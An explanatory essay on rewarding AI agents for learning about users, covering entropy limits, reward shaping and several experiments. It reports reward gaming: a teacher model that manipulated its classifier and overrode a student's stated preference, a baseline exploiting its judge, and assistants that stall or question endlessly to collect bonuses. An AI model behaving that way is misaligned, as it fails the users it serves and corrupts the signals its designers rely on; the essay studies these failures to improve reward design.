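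Volume removal nonetheless works fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues think this is because the search for the question that scores highest tends to get stuck on one that only scores well, and that question may be more informative. But the questions can still be hard to answer. In their example, a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The question divides the possible speeds in half, but the user can't tell the two options apart. Information gain would favour a question whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give confidently.

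Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In both simulations, those questions also included significantly fewer pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and participants significantly preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain. The groups were small, but the results agree with the theorem. Learning was also faster with information gain in tests with simulated users in four environments.

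### When the agent misjudges how people err

Information gain subtracts only the randomness that the agent's model of the person predicts. Bıyık and colleagues used a common model in which people usually choose the option with the higher reward but make more mistakes when the rewards are close. In this model, a person picks the better option 90% of the time if the rewards differ by 2.2, and picks each option half the time if the rewards are equal. When someone's answers are more random than the model predicts, the agent counts the excess as information.

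Suppose an assistant believes that a user is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, and that she answers wrongly 10% of the time. It doesn't consider that she might have no preference, but she has none and answers at random. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the seat she names by nine. The assistant stops asking when one seat is three answers ahead, which makes the odds 729 to 1. Random answers take nine questions on average to produce that lead, compared with just under four for a user who has a real preference and the expected error rate. The assistant ends up more than 99.8% sure of a preference that the indifferent user doesn't have.

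The definition of the bonus also matters. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she prefers the aisle, and she says "window". Its belief returns to 50–50. A bonus for reducing entropy would be −0.53 bit, because the assistant has become less certain. But many researchers, including Hou and colleagues, define information gain as how far the belief has moved, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a bonus of 0.74 bit for the same answer. The two bonuses are equal on average if the assistant's model of her errors is right. If she is answering at random, the entropy bonus can never total more than the 1 bit of uncertainty that the assistant began with, while the total Kullback–Leibler bonus keeps growing for as long as she contradicts herself.

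An agent that considers more hypotheses can mistake indifference for a complicated set of preferences. It might assume that a user's choice of seat depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the flight is long or leaves in the morning. These circumstances have 1,024 combinations. If the agent attributes every answer to the circumstances and none to chance, it will expect to learn a full bit from each combination it hasn't yet asked about. It will therefore treat a user who doesn't care where she sits as having 1,024 separate preferences to investigate.

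An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real preference as noise. Another user might want an aisle seat on short flights and a window seat on long ones. If the agent's model leaves out flight length, her answers look random, and an agent that is careful to ignore noise will conclude that she has no preference. Making an agent quicker to dismiss inconsistent answers therefore protects indifferent users but makes the agent more likely to miss complicated preferences.

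Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their human model limits their method, and suggest learning a separate model for each user. Their studies are mildly reassuring, since real people presumably don't follow the model exactly and information gain still did better than volume removal. But the researchers had participants rank the task's features first, to make their answers more consistent. The studies also didn't compare accurate and inaccurate models of human error, so they don't show how much an inaccurate model worsens the results.

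A simpler remedy is to let people say that they don't mind. In some of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer, which a simulated user could give when the difference between two options was too small to notice. This reduced the number of wrong answers, and identical options no longer got the best volume-removal score. The robot can also learn the smallest difference that a user notices, along with her preferences. That lets it represent indifference, which the assistant in the seat example couldn't do.

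### Rewarding better predictions

Hou and colleagues propose *Learning Progress Monitoring*, a method that doesn't require identifying random observations in advance. One neural network predicts the next observation. Another estimates how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The agent's reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise follows a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero when the information gain is zero.

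The first test of the new method used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new method's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. An older method that estimates noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and rewarded the random digits more until then. Another method from 2025, which rewards observations that differ from recent ones, rewarded the random digits more throughout.

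In a simulated three-room maze, the new method reached more places than any other method tested when a wall displayed random pixels, and also when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, one other method did slightly better. The new method's disadvantage without noise is clearer in a test where the agent drives a car in a valley. There, it reached 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, while an agent rewarded for disagreement among its predictors reached 91%. When the agent could trigger random observations, the new method reached 67% and the disagreement-based agent reached 61%. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the new method's results varied by about 15 points.

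An older method's performance dropped far more in the same test, from 91% to 13%. It rewards prediction errors only about things the agent can influence. That should exclude noise from a television that is always on, but in this test the agent's own actions triggered the noise. An assistant questioning an indifferent user is in a similar position, because she gives a random answer only because it asked.

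Hou and colleagues did not test their method on human answers. Its advantage is that a designer would not have to specify how people err, but it judges progress from many observations, and a user may answer only a few dozen questions before she loses patience. With so few answers, a chance pattern can look like a real preference. A user who picks at random between two seats will name the same one five times in a row about one time in sixteen, and a predictor trained on those answers will seem to have learned what she likes.

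## Why the questions may never stop

An agent rewarded for information gain earns nothing from a user's coin tosses. Under the right conditions, its reward for studying her real preferences runs out, because there is a limited amount to learn.

Suppose the agent starts with a fixed, finite list of hypotheses about what she wants and updates its belief by Bayes's rule. Let H₀ be the entropy of its belief at the start and Hₙ the entropy after n answers. The reductions add up to

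(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

In this telescoping sum, every entropy between H₀ and Hₙ is added once and subtracted once, leaving H₀ − Hₙ. Since Hₙ can't be negative, the total can't exceed H₀. The assistant with a ticket to buy and ten irrelevant questions to ask began with 10.88 bits of uncertainty, so it could gain at most that much information from those eleven facts.

A limit on information also limits the number of questions, as long as each question reduces the agent's reward. An agent that plans well starts a line of questioning only if it expects the gains to make up for the penalties. If the bonus is β per bit, each question carries a penalty of c, and the answers together can improve the decision by at most v, the agent expects to ask no more than (βH₀ + v) / c questions. With the earlier figures of β = 1.5, v = 3 and c = 1, that is about 19, and the assistant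 asked 11. If the reward leaves out the user's effort, c is zero and there is no limit. A user who misspeaks 10% of the time never fully removes the agent's doubt, so the agent could repeat one question forever, gaining less information each time.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use the limit to design an agent whose curiosity fades. Their agent, Inq, usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes explores instead, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its hypotheses include all of the infinitely many computable environments, but it favours simple ones strongly enough that its initial entropy is finite. Because it has a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring falls to zero and its performance approaches the best possible.

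The proof assumes that the true environment is among Inq's hypotheses, and it concerns only the long run. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that destroyed itself on its first move, after which no action could earn it any reward, would also meet this long-run standard. A user could likewise give up on an assistant long before its questions became rare.

The limit on expected gains is also an average over the people the agent thinks it might meet. To apply it to one real environment, Cohen and colleagues divide it by the agent's initial probability for that environment. If an assistant initially gave a user's actual tastes only a 1% chance, then by their argument the gains it expects along the way could add up to as much as 100 times H₀. People with unusual tastes may therefore face more questions than expected from the average.

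### Where new uncertainty comes from

After asking ten questions about tea and other trivia, an assistant can always think of ten more. If it considers yes and no equally likely for each question, every new question adds one bit to H₀, so H₀ is infinite if the questions never run out. Cohen and colleagues mention chatbots as agents that keep meeting new situations, because a person in a conversation never returns to the same state.

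An endless list of facts can contain a finite amount of information. Suppose the assistant gives the first fact a 1/2 chance of being unusual, the next a 1/4 chance, the next 1/8, and so on. The whole list then contains only about 3.2 bits. Inq's preference for simple hypotheses works in a similar way. But an assistant would need a reason to believe that people become so predictable, and a designer who only listed possible questions would not have given it one.

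New people also bring new uncertainty. If 90% of an assistant's users have preferred the train, asking each new user yields 0.47 bits instead of 1, so the total grows for as long as new users arrive. The limit still holds for each person, so this alone doesn't mean anyone has to answer questions forever.

Preferences also change, and each change gives the agent something new to learn. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) notes that a bonus that only shrinks with experience gives an agent no reason to check whether anything has changed. It describes one exception, a 1990 agent called Dyna-Q+, which gets a larger bonus for visiting a place the longer it has been away. An assistant with a similar bonus for questions would notice when someone's tastes changed, but it would also keep asking the same questions of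 someone whose tastes never did.

### Paying for being informed

The limit applies to rewards for *becoming* informed. A designer can easily reward *being* informed instead, and that reward has no limit.

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, each of whom preferred one of two learning styles. After each turn, a second language model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each style. One reward they tested was the probability this model gave to the student's true style, minus the 0.5 that a guess would score.

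If the second model becomes 95% confident in the true style, the teacher gets 0.45 for that turn and every turn afterwards, which adds up to 4.5 after ten turns and 9 after twenty. The teacher can keep collecting this reward without learning anything more, as long as it keeps the conversation going. Conversations did grow longer when Wan and colleagues trained with this reward. Rewarding only the improvement in accuracy gives 0.45 once, for the rise from 50% to 95%, and the improvements can't add up to more than 0.5 however long the conversation lasts.

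A reward for learning can also be unlimited if the agent's "belief" doesn't follow Bayes's rule. Wan and colleagues prompted the second model for probabilities instead of using Bayesian updating, and never trained it during the experiment. Suppose one remark moves such a model from 50% to 90% and another moves it back. If the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a belief has moved, the agent receives 0.53 bits for the first change and 0.74 for the second. The estimate is back at 50%, but the agent has gained about 1.27 bits and can repeat the process.

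A Bayesian agent can change its mind and change it back, but it can't expect to do so often. Its current belief has to equal the average of the beliefs it might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If it is 90% sure, the chance that it ever falls to 50% is at most one in five, because even if it became certain in the other four cases, the average would be only 90%. The chance of five such falls, with a return to 90% between them, is at most 1 in 3,125. A language model that reads a conversation has no such constraint on its estimates. If the reward depended on how far those estimates moved, an agent in training might discover which remarks moved them most.

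Rewarding the change in accuracy or entropy avoids this problem even if the estimates are poor, because the second swing subtracts exactly as much reward as the first one added.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Rewards that add up to zero around a loop have a well-established use in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm found that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting an extra reward meant to guide it. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), showed how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds a reward of

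γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in potential. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the idea in terms of loops: an agent that returns to where it started has gained nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which behaviour is best, apart from simply rescaling the original reward. Neither the reward for being informed nor the one for moving the belief has this guarantee.

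*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to agents that can't see everything they need to know. It makes the potential a function of the agent's belief. The potential can be higher when the agent is more certain, so the agent is rewarded for becoming more certain. Wan and colleagues cite this result to support rewarding improvements in a teacher's knowledge of its student.

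To see how the extra rewards cancel, suppose the potential is the accuracy minus 0.5 and γ is 0.95. On the first turn the student reveals her learning style, and the accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The teacher receives 0.95 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.475. On every later turn the accuracy stays the same, and the teacher receives 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5, or −0.025. If the conversation never ends, these later losses, after discounting, add up to −0.475, so the teacher's extra rewards total zero. A teacher that never learned the student's style would also total zero, because it would receive zero on every turn. Only the reward for teaching well distinguishes the two teachers.

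The bonus can still be useful during training. Wan and colleagues argue that when a reward for suiting the student comes only at the end of a conversation, a model has difficulty working out which early remarks earned it. A bonus for learning her style arrives as soon as the teacher asks the right question. (The version they trained with leaves out γ, so it matches the theorem exactly only if there is no discounting.)

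Fully successful training would produce an agent that treated inquiry as a means, even though it had been rewarded for inquiring. Training usually falls short of that, and the theorem covers only optimal behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that a partly trained model will lose the question-asking habit that the bonus helped create.

### When the conversation ends

The small losses in the teaching example cancel the bonus only if they continue forever. If the conversation ends after ten turns, the teacher has paid back only part of its 0.475, and it keeps about 0.30. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula. After N steps,

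total with bonus = total without bonus + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The agent's behaviour affects its final state but not its first, so of the two, only the final state's potential can affect which behaviour is best. Grześ gives the example of an agent that can finish in one of two places. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The bonus makes the place with no reward more attractive whenever γ is above about 0.1.

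The ordinary information bonus has the same flaw. If the potential is β times the fall in entropy since the start, then without discounting the change in potential equals the bonus that led the ticket assistant to ask eleven questions. That bonus has the form the theorem requires, but the assistant kept the full bonus of 16.3 it had earned for 10.88 bits when the conversation ended.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever the process stops. The assistant then has to return its whole bonus when it buys the ticket. If it has asked all eleven questions, it returns 16.3 and is left with −1, the same as the user. If it has asked only about the ticket, it returns 1.3 and is left with 9. It now does best by asking one question. Grześ notes that an earlier proposal, to give no bonus on the last step, doesn't work because the agent would keep the bonuses from earlier steps.

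The final potential has to be zero however the conversation ends, even if it ends at a turn limit. The agent must also be unable to keep its bonus by never finishing. When there is no discounting, Grześ assumes either that the number of steps is limited or that every step before the goal carries a penalty. Without either constraint, an assistant could ask all its questions and keep its bonus without ever buying the ticket.

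### Why an agent may never act

An ordinary information bonus, with no repayment at the end, can also prevent an agent from acting. Suppose the assistant already knows which ticket the user wants, and buying it is worth 10 but ends the conversation. It has an endless supply of irrelevant questions, each of which brings a bonus of 1.5 and costs 1, for a net reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of γ, asking forever is worth

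0.5 / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, this comes to 5, and the assistant buys the ticket. If γ is 0.99, it comes to 50, and the assistant never buys it. No compromise, such as asking twenty questions and then buying, does better than both of these extremes. If one question is worth a delay, the assistant faces the same choice after hearing the answer, and makes the same decision. In general, if acting is worth V and each question carries I bits, the agent never acts when

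βI − c > (1 − γ)V.

The more the agent values the future, the easier this condition is to meet. A designer might make an assistant more patient so that it plans further ahead, then find that it keeps asking questions and never acts. Rewarding the agent for being informed has the same effect. If that reward is 0.45 per turn and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing the conversation indefinitely is worth 45.

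An agent with a limited supply of questions eventually acts, but possibly too late. With one irrelevant question left and no discounting, the assistant would accept up to a 5% chance that the ticket would sell out while the user answered, because the expected loss of at most 0.5 would not exceed the reward for asking.

This kind of paralysis occurs only when acting would prevent the agent from getting some answers. If the assistant can buy the ticket and keep asking questions, the bonus gives it no reason to wait, though the user still has to deal with the questions. Some actions rule out particular answers without ending the conversation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete one of two old drafts and doesn't care which. Once it deletes one, it can no longer ask her to compare them. A large enough bonus would make it put off the deletion until she had answered a question that didn't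 matter to her.

Even without any bonus, an agent can also become paralyzed if its designer requires it to be nearly certain before it acts. Suppose the user never misspeaks, but there is a 5% chance that she has misread the question. If she has, she is equally likely to answer "train" or "plane", and will repeat that answer however often the assistant asks. The assistant starts out 70% sure that she wants the train. When she says "train", its confidence rises to 98.9%, and asking again can't raise it any further. If the assistant had to be 99% sure before acting, it would never buy her a ticket, even though buying the train ticket would have an expected value of 9.89 out of a possible 10.

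A bonus for learning and a 99% confidence rule can both paralyze an agent, but only the rule might make it repeat a question. The person's second answer would carry no information, so an agent with the bonus would have no reason to ask for it. An agent with the rule might keep asking anyway, because it hasn't reached 99% confidence and the rule doesn't depend on whether another answer would help. An agent that calculates the expected value of information avoids both problems, because it acts as soon as no further answer would be worth the trouble of asking.

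Waiting for more certainty is sometimes the right choice. Eck and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that earned 10 points for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving the area. A robot that planned only a few steps ahead tended to leave early for the guaranteed 10 points. One of their potentials encouraged it to become certain about every rock before leaving, and it then scored much higher on the original task. This caution helped because the missing information was about rocks the robot could profitably sample, and because the robot planned too few steps ahead to account for their value on its own.

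### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Human curiosity can end when a question is answered. A mystery reader stops wondering who committed the murder when the detective explains it. Psychologists call the desire for a particular piece of information *specific curiosity*, and Ady and colleagues propose it as a model for machines. One of its properties, which they call *cessation when satisfied*, is that the learner stops being motivated to find an answer once it has one. They contrast this with intrinsic rewards, which encourage an agent to return to whatever situation produced the reward. An assistant with specific curiosity would ask which seat the user preferred and, once told, have no further motive to ask about seats.

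Ady and colleagues found little direct evidence that people's curiosity stops in this way. In the main experiment they cite, by Wiggin and colleagues (2019), everyone saw a blurred picture and only some then saw the clear version. Those who hadn't seen it reported more curiosity on a questionnaire. Fastrich and Murayama (2018) found that people who had been curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues interpret this as a new instance of curiosity rather than the old one continuing. Even on that interpretation, people who get one answer are still ready to ask another question.

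Specific curiosity also ends when something else demands the learner's attention, a property that Ady and colleagues call *transience*. This would help with paralysis. For example, an assistant asking about a user's tastes would stop and book a hotel room when only one was left.

In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022), a simple agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid. Whenever the agent reaches the centre square, the program picks a target square that will satisfy the agent's curiosity and creates temporary values that lead it there. When the agent arrives, the program erases those values. Separate long-term values record which places the agent has come to prefer. The grid never gives any reward.

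Each search ended when it succeeded. After 5,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs, the target squares had gained little long-term value, so the agent did not learn to keep returning to answers it already had. The centre square, where new searches began, had gained the most, and the agent learned to take increasingly direct routes back to it.

Ady and colleagues built this in deliberately, calling it *voluntary exposure* and comparing it to people's taste for puzzles and mystery novels. In an assistant, it would bring back the endless questions. The assistant would stop asking about seats once it knew the answer, then steer the conversation towards whatever subject most often gave it something new to ask. A designer could leave voluntary exposure out, since in the prototype it comes from one small change to the rule that updates the long-term values.

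The prototype's designers also specified which squares would satisfy the agent's curiosity, so the agent didn't have to work out what counts as an answer. An assistant would have to judge when a reply was good enough. If it were satisfied at 95% confidence, it would settle on the train after one reply from the user who misspeaks 10% of the time. The user who might have misread the question could never satisfy it if it needed 99%.

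## Agents trained with a reward for learning about their users

According to the ticket assistant calculations, a bonus for learning can lengthen conversations and distract an agent from its task. Wan and colleagues tested several such bonuses on language models that had to hold actual conversations. One model was the teacher whose simulated students each preferred to learn through either stories or hands-on exercises. Another acted as a fitness coach, questioning a client for several turns and then recommending an exercise strategy. The client's hidden profile determined which strategy was right.

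Language models also played the students and clients and scored the finished conversations. Another model, the classifier, estimated each user's type from the conversation so far, and the bonus depended on those estimates. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the classifier and 2 billion for each of the others, according to *deepmind curio*, a blog post about the experiment.

The six versions of the bonus differ mainly in two ways. A bonus can depend on accuracy (the probability the classifier gives to the user's true type) or only on the classifier's certainty, whether or not it has the right type. It can also reward the level of accuracy or certainty on every turn, or only the change since the previous turn. The table shows how accuracy and certainty can differ when the classifier starts at 50–50 about a student who likes stories. It gives the bonus for a turn that raises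 the classifier's probability for the right style to 95%, and for one that raises its probability for the wrong style to 95%.

| Bonus | 95% sure she likes stories | 95% sure she likes exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Change in the logarithm of accuracy (bits) | +0.93 | −3.32 |
| Fall in entropy (bits) | +0.71 | +0.71 |

With the entropy bonus, a teacher gains as much by misleading the classifier as by informing it.

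### Better lessons and a controlling teacher

All the accuracy bonuses made the teacher significantly better at adapting to its students. Wan and colleagues measured this by having Google's Gemini model compare the teacher's conversations with those of the baseline, a teacher trained without a bonus.

The bonuses tended to lower the overall quality of the lessons. Bonuses for changes in accuracy did less damage than bonuses for the accuracy reached on every turn, and Gemini rated the teacher trained on changes in log accuracy significantly higher than the baseline and all the other teachers. This result fits the argument that a designer should reward an agent for becoming informed instead of being informed, but it isn't a clean test because that teacher's bonus also used the logarithm, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

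Entropy bonuses produced what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". Teachers trained with these bonuses did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one conversation, a student said that she preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on exercises. Wan and colleagues think the teacher had learned to convince the classifier that every student was of the same type, which would earn the full entropy bonus whatever the student had asked for.

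The baseline teacher also found a shortcut. It settled on "role-playing video", a blend of styles that no student had asked for, and the model that scored finished lessons rated it highly without taking the student's preference into account. Training can therefore go wrong without any reward for learning about the user. The controlling teacher is evidence about one kind of bonus rather than about inquiry in general.

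The fitness coach did much better. Before reinforcement learning, it recommended the right strategy to 54% of clients. Training with a reward only for the final recommendation raised this to 68.5%, and adding the best bonus raised it to 87.5%. Wan and colleagues suspect that the coach without a bonus had memorized which superficial details went with which strategy, and so did poorly with clients it hadn't met in training. The coaches with a bonus learned to ask questions that distinguished between types of client.

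Even a bonus for reducing entropy helped the coach. *deepmind curio* reports a success rate of about 84% with it. This is probably because the coach's main reward depended on the client's true profile. If the coach had led the classifier to the wrong profile and then acted on it, it would have kept the bonus but failed at the task. The teacher's main reward didn't depend on the student's style, so the teacher lost none of that reward by ignoring her. If this explanation is right, an information bonus is most dangerous where the task reward is a poor measure of whether the agent has served the person, which is also where designers are most tempted to add one.

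The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. Wan and colleagues say there that the method improves personalization while maintaining conversation quality, but this depends on the choice of bonus.

Every user in these experiments was simulated, and *deepmind curio* notes that the simulated students tended to agree with whatever the model suggested. A real student might have objected to the exercises or left, so the experiment may overstate how easily a teacher can ignore a student without consequences. The judge was also a language model, and its scores may not reflect what a student would value in a lesson.

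The experiment is also limited by having only two learning styles. If the classifier starts at 50–50, there is only one bit to learn about each student, and that bit is relevant to the lesson. The teacher had no equivalent of the ten questions about tea and other trivia. The results show that a badly chosen bonus can prolong or distort a conversation, but not whether a teacher would go on to ask irrelevant questions after learning what it needed.

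The accuracy bonuses are difficult to use with real people because they require the user's true type. The designer chooses a simulated student's type, but nobody knows a new user's type in advance. An entropy bonus doesn't require the true type, so it is the easiest version to use outside the laboratory, but it is also the version that produced the controlling teacher.

### A bonus that fades

Researchers in robotics had already used uncertainty about preferences as a reward. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu et al., 2022) studies robots that learn from comparisons. A teacher watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A *reward model*, a neural network trained on many such choices, predicts how good any behaviour is, and the robot trains on those predictions.

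Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same choices. The models start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about behaviour that the teacher has judged often and disagree about the rest. At each step t, the robot receives

average prediction + βₜ × standard deviation of the predictions.

If the models rate a movement at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus adds only about 0.01, but that is enough to draw the robot towards behaviour on which the teacher's opinion is unclear. The teacher then sees clips of that behaviour and gives answers that improve the models more than answers about familiar behaviour would.

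Liang and colleagues shrank the weight on the bonus at every step, according to βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ, so that the robot would focus more on the learned task reward as training went on. Of the three decay rates they tried, the fastest halves the weight about every 700 steps and the slowest about every 69,000.

The bonus needs something like decay to end it, because it rewards the robot for being somewhere uncertain, whether or not the robot learns anything there. Liang and colleagues also expected disagreement among the models to disappear as the teacher answered more queries, but disagreement falls only while answers keep arriving. In their experiments the teacher made a fixed number of comparisons, which in some runs ran out midway through training, and the models then stopped changing. Without decay, a movement on which the models still disagreed would have earned the same bonus on every repetition,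 even though no more answers were coming to resolve the disagreement.

The bonus helped the robots learn their tasks. On seven simulated tasks for a robot arm, agents with RUNE matched or beat the same algorithms without it at every number of comparisons tested. With 5,000 comparisons, RUNE raised the success rate from 94% to 99% for opening a drawer and from 66% to 80% for unlocking a door. Each condition had only five runs, and the door results varied by about 40 percentage points between runs, so the consistency across tasks is more persuasive than any single gain. RUNE also learned faster than three bonuses for general novelty, which rewarded the robot for visiting unfamiliar situations regardless of what the teacher thought of them.

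The teacher in all these tests was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward and couldn't tire or become annoyed. The experiments therefore support using a small, temporary bonus only during training, and provide little evidence about an assistant that still has a bonus when it interacts with people.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, report a similar result for a health coach built on a language model. A small information bonus early in the conversation helped the coach identify a user's traits sooner and meet more of the user's goals. Seven real people used the coach and rated 280 of its turns, but the bonus was tested in a simulator.

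### A reward for information that led to fewer questions

An information bonus can also reduce the number of questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a "clarifier" to work alongside an agent that serves simulated shop or airline customers, whose first requests are vague. After the agent uses a software tool, such as an order search, the clarifier reads the result and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

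The training data include a written statement of what each customer really wants. The reward for a question is

average log-probability of the true goal after the answer − average log-probability before it,

where the average runs over the words of the statement (strictly, over tokens, which are words or parts of words). The clarifier itself supplies both probabilities. By training step 200 the average reward had reached about 0.15, which means that a question and its answer made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable. Silence changes nothing and earns zero.

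Deng and colleagues compared this reward with several alternatives, using the same agent each time.

| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Rewarded by an AI judge of question quality | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Rewarded for the goal's probability after the answer | 2.4 | 12.8% |
| Rewarded for the change in that probability | 1.3 | 17.8% |

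The agent completed only 18% of tasks even when given the customer's full request at the start, so the best clarifier achieved nearly all the improvement that better information could provide. The same clarifier also raised the average success rate of four other agents. Across all five, the average rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task.

The ticket assistant asked eleven questions because it earned a bonus for any fact about its user. This clarifier learned to ask roughly one, because Deng and colleagues reward only information about the customer's goal in the present task. Learning that she prefers tea would earn no reward, and possibly a negative one. Deng and colleagues explain that when the goal is already clear, an unnecessary exchange adds distracting text, which makes the goal harder to predict and brings the reward below zero.

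That protection is incomplete because the reward leaves out the customer's time. A question that makes the goal even slightly more probable still scores better than silence. Training also compares several candidate responses to the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If most candidates are questions with a small positive reward, silence falls below the average and training discourages it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system should weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user.

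They also had to make their simulated customers less forthcoming. When a customer revealed her whole goal in reply to any question, the clarifier could earn the reward with generic questions. The customers used in training therefore disclosed information only in response to specific, relevant questions.

Some of the differences in the table may be partly due to chance. The tests used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so three percentage points on the airline tasks is one or two tasks. The gap between 12.8% and 17.8% in the last two rows is also hard to attribute to the reward, unless the two versions treated silence differently. All the candidates in a group start from the same conversation, so subtracting the log-probability before the answer shifts every score by the same amount. That should leave the comparison between candidates, and hence the training, unchanged. The improvement across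 five agents is better evidence that the clarifier works, though it doesn't show that rewarding the change in log-probability was the reason.

### When a useful step becomes the goal

A designer may reward inquiry without intending to. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model fitted to people's choices between responses, much like the reward models in RUNE. Raters might prefer a reply that asks a question even when the assistant already knew enough to act, because a question can seem attentive and rarely contains a factual error. The reward model would then learn to score questions highly.

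Careful raters can cause the same problem. Suppose a rater compares two unfinished conversations about a trip. In one, the assistant has found out what the user wants, and in the other it hasn't. Neither has reached a booking. She sensibly prefers the first, because it is likely to end better. The usual formula for fitting a reward model, which Liang and colleagues also use, doesn't allow for that reason. It gives the probability that she prefers the first conversation as

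e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₀)),

where R₁ and R₀ are the total rewards already earned in each. If raters choose the first conversation 90% of the time, the model has to put R₁ above R₀ by about 2.2. No booking has taken place, so it assigns those 2.2 points to finding out what the user wants. The programmed teacher in the RUNE experiments couldn't cause this error, because it added up only the true rewards within each clip and took no account of what might follow.

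*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines the general problem of agents that confuse a person's instrumental goals with her terminal ones. It distinguishes a state's *reward*, which is how good the state is in itself, from its *value*, which also includes what the state makes possible later. The paper measures a state's relative value as the expected total of all future rewards, after subtracting from each one the highest average reward that any policy can achieve.

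To see how the two can be confused, suppose an assistant plans trips for one client after another. It spends 21 steps finding out what a client wants. At step 22 it knows, and at step 23 it makes a booking worth 23 to her. The booking is the only source of reward, and the next client arrives right after it, so the best policy earns an average of 1 per step. But at step 22 the assistant could ask the client to confirm her wishes again instead of making the booking, which would leave it at step 22.

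The true reward at step 22 is zero, but the relative value is 10. Starting from there and subtracting 1 at every step, the running total goes to −1, jumps to 21 when the assistant makes the booking, then falls by 1 per step until it reaches zero and the cycle starts again. The average of the running total over the cycle is 10. (In this case the discounted total that the paper uses approaches the same number as the discount factor approaches 1.)

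Now suppose that the reward model mixes in a little of the value, so that the assistant receives

true reward + λ × relative value.

Serving clients normally still earns an average reward of 1 per step, because the relative values average zero over the cycle. Asking for confirmation forever earns 10λ per step. If λ is 0.09, asking forever earns 0.9 per step, so the assistant makes the booking. If λ is 0.11, it earns 1.1, so the assistant never books anything and the true reward falls from 1 per step to zero.

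An error of about 10% is therefore enough to make the assistant useless. If each client took 103 steps instead of 23, an error of just over 2% would be enough, because the relative value of knowing what the client wants would be 50 times the average reward. Making bookings more valuable wouldn't help, since the value of being about to make one would rise in proportion. The danger is greatest when learning what the client wants takes a long time and the agent can linger afterward. Rewarding changes in value, as potential-based shaping does, would remove the incentive to linger, because another confirmation wouldn't change the value.

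Using a related quantity, *advantage*, as the reward avoids this problem in this example. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where a learner confuses the two. At step 22, booking has an advantage of zero. Another confirmation delays everything by one step and loses the average reward of 1, so its advantage is −1. An assistant that treated advantage as its reward would therefore make the booking.

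The criterion raters use to compare responses could therefore matter a great deal. Raters who consider whether the assistant should have asked that question at that point are judging something close to advantage, while those who consider whether the conversation is going well are judging something closer to value. Even ratings close to advantage could mislead a reward model that didn't account for the circumstances in which each question was asked. If most of the questions in its training data were good ones, it might learn to reward questions in general.

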